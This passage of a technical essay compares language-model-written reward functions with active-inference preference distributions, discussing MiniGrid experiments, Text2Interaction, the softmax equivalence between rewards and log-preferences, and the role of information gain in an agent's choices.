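Whether the cycle of testing and revising caused the improvement is less clear, because the prompt for revisions listed common mistakes and the prompt for single attempts did not. Success on the corridor puzzle was 86.7% with this list and specific warnings, 70.7% without the warnings, and 11.5% with neither, when the model received only its numerical results. The researchers then gave single attempts and revisions the same advice and a full description of the interface, using Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two puzzles. None of the six comparisons showed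 a statistically reliable benefit from revising. The interface errors also disappeared, which suggests that a translator for preferences would benefit from an equally complete list of observation channels and their units.

The warnings were sometimes wrong. In a small test on the corridor puzzle, removing the check that flagged high reward with few successes raised the success rate from 71% to 100%. An agent that earns bonuses without finishing the puzzle early in training may still be making progress.

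Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, also found that the reward that scores best can depend on how far the agent has trained. They copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly with a different candidate reward, and scored all the copies on the real task. On a simulated robot arm task, early comparisons were unstable or favored a reward for rough progress, while later ones favored a reward closer to the actual goal. An agent that began with the rough reward and then switched reached an average peak success of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for one that used the task reward throughout. With one set of rewards written by a language model, the same schedule raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639, but with another set the peak rose only from 0.145 to 0.207.

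These results are weaker evidence about translating goals than they may seem, because MiniGrid's own reward already specified the goal correctly. An agent without extra rewards failed because it seldom stumbled on the solution, and the language model's rewards helped it learn. An active inference agent with an accurate generative model could do without these extra rewards, since it can predict what the key and the door lead to without having tried them. A designer could also test a new preference vector by having the agent plan again, with no training.

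But that advantage depends on having a good model and a short plan. Torresan and colleagues' grid agents had to learn their model, and they did much better with intermediate goals, which serve the same purpose as extra rewards. Long plans are hard to find even with a perfect model. MiniGrid has seven actions, so a 20-move solution is one of about 80 quadrillion possible sequences, and a planner that cannot check them all will need intermediate goals too.

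### Preference functions for a robot's movements

*Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia et al., 2024) uses a language model to write something close to a preference distribution for a robot arm that hands people tools and rearranges objects. Given an instruction such as "Hand me the screwdriver, and make sure that I can comfortably grab it!", a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 lists the steps and writes a short Python function for each one. Each function estimates the probability F that the person would be happy with a particular way of carrying out the step. A separate, trained component estimates the probability Q that the robot can physically do it. The planner searches for the movements with the highest product of all the Fs and Qs.

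Many earlier systems added such scores instead of multiplying them. Thumm and colleagues illustrate the difference with three ways to pick up the screwdriver and hand it over.

| Plan | Q for each step | F for each step | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy but unwelcome | 1.0, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Welcome but impossible | 0, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Acceptable on both counts | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.08 |

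The sum favors a plan whose first step cannot succeed because it adds probabilities instead of their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a planner that used ln F and ln Q as rewards would choose the same plan as Thumm and colleagues' planner. They instead present the failure as a weakness of treating preferences as rewards, which require a designer to balance success against satisfaction by hand.

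The balance between success and satisfaction still depends on numbers that somebody chose. In one of the paper's example functions, for "Place the object left of the blue box", the probability of approval rises linearly from 0 when the object and the box have the same left-right position to 1 when the object is 10 centimeters farther left. The instruction doesn't specify a distance. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of placing the object successfully at 5 centimeters and a 60% chance at 10. Multiplying each chance by the probability of approval gives scores of 0.45 and 0.60, so the robot aims for 10 centimeters. If approval had reached 1 at 5 centimeters, the scores would have been 0.90 and 0.60, and the robot would have chosen the nearer spot.

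Eighteen people, 16 of them with experience in robotics, tried the screwdriver task with a real arm. 94% of participants preferred Text2Interaction to a system that planned only for success and ignored preferences about movement, and 83% agreed that Text2Interaction built their preferences into the robot's plan. When participants gave their own instructions, 67% preferred the result to the one from the researchers' standard instruction. The study shows that people like having their preferences about movement respected, but it doesn't show that probabilities are a better way to write those preferences than rewards.

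A simulation with ten tasks did include the additive system. Text2Interaction succeeded about as often as that system or more often, and it matched the preferences significantly better, as measured by the researchers' handwritten functions. It did worst on vague requests, such as placing an object "as far left of the table as possible", because the language model and the researchers had chosen reasonable but conflicting ways to score distance.

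### The same numbers in two forms

Let R(o) be the reward for outcome o. The corresponding preference distribution is

C(o) = exp(R(o)) / Z

This is the softmax function again, with Z as the sum of exp(R) over all outcomes. Taking logarithms gives

ln C(o) = R(o) − ln Z

so each log-preference is the reward minus a constant. Over T steps, a policy's pragmatic value is its expected total reward minus T ln Z. Every policy of that length loses the same T ln Z, so pragmatic value and expected reward rank the policies identically. The conversion also works in reverse, with ln C(o) as the reward.

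The vector 2, 0, −2 in the tea example is therefore a list of rewards. If a translator ranks a spill above no tea, penalizes lateness too heavily or omits the glass on the counter, it makes the same mistake whether it writes rewards or preferences. The earlier bound on the loss from wrong log-preferences also applies to wrong rewards, because it depends only on averages of numbers.

The conversion would also preserve the fault that made the MiniGrid agent walk in circles. Suppose a planner looks 100 steps ahead, reaching the goal is worth 1 nat once, and every step forward is worth 0.02 nats. Walking in circles for 100 steps is worth 2 nats, so the planner prefers it to a short walk to the goal.

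The formula also assumes that R measures how much an outcome is worth to somebody, and many convenient rewards do not. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, gives the example of a paraglider choosing between two mountains. One is 1 kilometer high with a 60% chance of a successful climb, and the other is 1.5 kilometers high with a 40% chance. If the reward is the height in kilometers, both have an expected reward of 0.6, and an active inference agent is indifferent between them. But most people would probably not value the higher flight 50% more. If its value grows with the square root of the height, the expected values are 0.60 for the lower mountain and 0.49 for the higher one, so the lower mountain is better. A translator given "the higher the better" has to choose how value grows with height, whether it writes a reward or a preference distribution.

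Some rewards are harder to convert into preference distributions. "Run as far as you can" suggests a reward of 1 per meter with no upper limit. The exponential of that reward grows so fast that the normalizing constant Z is infinite, so no probability distribution corresponds to it. A designer has to set a maximum distance first. Mazzaglia and colleagues mention one such solution, which treats the highest possible reward as the preferred observation.

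The constant ln Z also matters when policies differ in length. Log-preferences are all zero or negative, so each extra step the planner scores can only lower a policy's total. With the vector 2, 0, −2, observing "no tea" twice has a total log-preference of −4.29, while a single "spilled" has −4.14. If a spill ended the episode and the planner stopped scoring there, the robot would have a reason to spill the tea immediately rather than wait two steps. Positive rewards can instead encourage an agent to put off finishing. Scoring every policy over the same number of steps avoids both problems.

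Reward code can also store information during an episode. Wang and colleagues' functions do this, so they can give a bonus only the first time the agent picks up a key. A separate preference distribution for each time step doesn't store this information, so the designer would have to add an observation channel that records whether the agent has already held the key, as with "Bring me one cup".

### Two rooms

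The equivalence covers only pragmatic value, but active inference agents minimize expected free energy, which includes more than pragmatic value. Suppose a robot can wait in the study or the bedroom, and its preference distribution assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The robot can always see which room it is in, so observation ambiguity is zero and its expected free energy equals its risk. It can go straight to either room, or take a faulty revolving door that lets it out in the study 70% of the time and in the bedroom 30% of the time.

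| Policy | Risk | Expected reward, using ln C |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the study | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Go to the bedroom | 1.20 | −1.20 |
| Take the revolving door | 0 | −0.61 |

A reward maximizer goes to the study. The active inference agent takes the revolving door, because the outcomes it predicts then match its preferences exactly. When expected free energy is split into pragmatic value and information gain, the door has lower pragmatic value, but this is offset by the 0.61 nats of information the robot gains by finding out which room it ended up in. Without the door, an agent that picks the policy with the lowest expected free energy, G, also goes to the study. If it samples policies from a softmax of −G, it goes to the study 70% of the time and the bedroom 30%.

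In a preference distribution, a probability of 0.7 for the study represents both how much better the study is and how often the agent should expect to be there. Someone who says "I'd rather you waited in the study" means only that the study is better, and wouldn't expect to find the robot in the bedroom.

The distribution does not even suit an instruction to spend 70% of the time in the study. If the robot planned seven steps there and three in the bedroom, it would be certain of its location at each step, and its total risk would be 6.11 nats, compared with 3.57 for staying in the study throughout. Risk is lowest when the robot is uncertain of its location at every step, with a 70% chance of being in the study, but the speaker wanted it to divide its time between the rooms.

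The disagreement with the reward maximizer fades as preferences get stronger. If the translator multiplies both log-preferences by ten and normalizes again, the study has a preferred probability of 0.9998. Going to the study then has a risk of 0.0002, compared with 1.93 for the revolving door, so the active inference agent chooses the study, as the reward maximizer does.

The level of detail in a sensor's readings can change what the agent does. Suppose the study has a reward of 0.5 and the bedroom 0, so the robot goes to the study. An engineer then installs a better sensor that distinguishes the two ends of the bedroom, and gives each end a reward of 0. If the robot can't predict which end it will reach, going to the bedroom now offers ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. That exceeds the study's reward advantage of 0.5, so the robot goes to the bedroom. A reward maximizer would still choose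 the study. To keep the original behavior, the engineer has to divide the bedroom's preferred probability of 0.38 between its two ends, instead of copying the reward to both and normalizing again.

### The price of information

Expected free energy adds information gain to pragmatic value at a fixed rate, with one nat of information worth one nat of log-preference. A designer therefore doesn't need a separate exploration bonus, but the scale of the preferences matters. In the tea example, waiting scored better with the values 2, 0 and −3, but carrying the tea scored better with those values halved. A reward maximizer would wait in both cases, because waiting has the higher expected reward at any scale.

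A translator that writes rewards for a pure reward maximizer can thus ignore their overall scale, while one that writes preferences cannot. In practice, the contrast is less sharp, because most reinforcement learning systems also add something to encourage exploration. In their MiniGrid experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the agent a small bonus for varying its actions. They also tested a bonus for reaching situations the agent cannot yet predict. On a small version of the key-and-door puzzle, agents succeeded 100% of the time when the weight on this bonus was 0.01, 15% when it was 0.1, and 4.5% when it was 0.5. Somebody has to find a workable weight in either framework, which in active inference means choosing the scale of the preferences.

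Active inference researchers sometimes add a separate weight anyway. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that the terms of expected free energy can have very different scales, and that reducing the weight on exploration may speed up learning when there is little to explore. In one experiment, Dutta and colleagues used a program to test which of six prompts best helped a language model answer science questions. Their version of expected free energy combined information about which prompt was best with the expected improvement in accuracy, and the weight on information decreased as testing went on.

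An agent can also seek information without a bonus for it. Kuhn discusses a T-maze in which the agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm once it has entered. The correct arm is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Guessing has an expected reward of 0, while reading the cue first and entering the correct arm has a reward of 1. A reward maximizer that plans both moves and can act on what it reads will therefore check the cue. Kuhn uses this to answer an earlier claim that such an agent would not care about the cue. The built-in term makes a difference when the agent cannot plan far enough to use what it learns, or when the information has no use, as with the revolving door.

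### The dispute over reward engineering

Wen argues that active inference can remove the need for reward engineering. An engineer who trains a laboratory robot by reward has to foresee every hazard and penalize each one, which Wen calls a combinatorially explosive task. Wen expects an agent with safety preferences in C to work out careful procedures for itself.

The formula weakens most of this argument. A preference that puts a spill 2.94 nats below no spill is the same as a penalty of 2.94. The designer still has to think of the hazard, give it an observation channel and choose a number. In Wen's laboratory example, a slightly different number would have changed what a hurried robot did. Hazards that nobody thought of get flat preferences, just as they get no penalty in a reward function.

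Wen's argument is stronger for goals that change. When people's priorities shift, an agent that has learned its behavior from one reward may need retraining, while an agent that plans from C can use new preferences immediately. But this benefit comes from planning, and the planner in Language to Rewards could use a new reward just as easily. In both cases, someone has to notice the change and supply new numbers. Mazzaglia and colleagues claim less than Wen, describing both defining preferences for artificial agents and defining rewards as "problematic".

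Dutta and colleagues say they do not treat active inference as a rival to reinforcement learning. They cite Beren Millidge and coauthors, who compared active inference with control as inference, which restates reinforcement learning as a probability problem, and concluded that the two differ mainly in how they encode rewards, goals or preferences. This fits the derivation, in which pragmatic value and expected reward rank policies identically. Dutta and colleagues locate the practical difference in exploration, which active inference includes from the start and reinforcement learning usually adds. The revolving door example shows that exploration can change which policy the agent chooses even when it has nothing useful to learn, so a translator cannot treat the two frameworks as interchangeable.

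In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) argue that rewards are not preferences, because rewards are a fixed property of the environment, while preferences are part of an agent's beliefs and can change with its priorities. The two-room example supports their conclusion for a different reason, which is that a preference distribution also sets how often outcomes should occur. Their own reason is weaker. The numbers are equally hard to choose whether they belong to the environment or the agent, and rewards can change too. Wu and colleagues, for example, switched from one reward to another during training. Such a switch can destabilize an agent that is still learning, though, so changing a planner's preferences may well be simpler.

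Murray-Smith and colleagues also say that preferences are "commonly found to be more intuitive to set", but they cite no evidence for this. Elsewhere, they expect that learning how to elicit and calibrate preferences will take significant work. The claim is plausible for some goals. A person can easily say that a room should be about 20 degrees and rarely below 18, which is nearly a probability distribution. The claim is much less convincing for rare disasters, because few people have any intuition for the difference between a probability of one in a million and one in a billion, a gap of 6.9 nats in log probability.

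An experiment could settle whether rewards or preferred probabilities are easier for a language model to write, but none of these researchers ran one. Wang and colleagues tested only rewards, and Thumm and colleagues compared two ways of combining scores. A fair test would give one model the same instructions and list of outcomes in two conditions, asking for rewards in one and preferred probabilities in the other. The experimenters would convert both to log-preferences, run them through the same planner, and ask the people who gave the instructions to judge the resulting behavior.

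The two conditions could easily produce different numbers, even though the formula makes them interchangeable. Programmers often write rewards as round numbers, such as 100 for success and −100 for a crash, and a language model may have learned to do the same from their code. Read as log-preferences, those values make success about 10⁸⁷ times as probable as a crash, and no realistic amount of information would affect the agent's choice. If the same model wrote probabilities, it might give 0.95 for success and 0.05 for a crash, a difference of only 2.94 nats in log-preference. The agent would then accept a substantial risk of crashing to avoid minor inconveniences.
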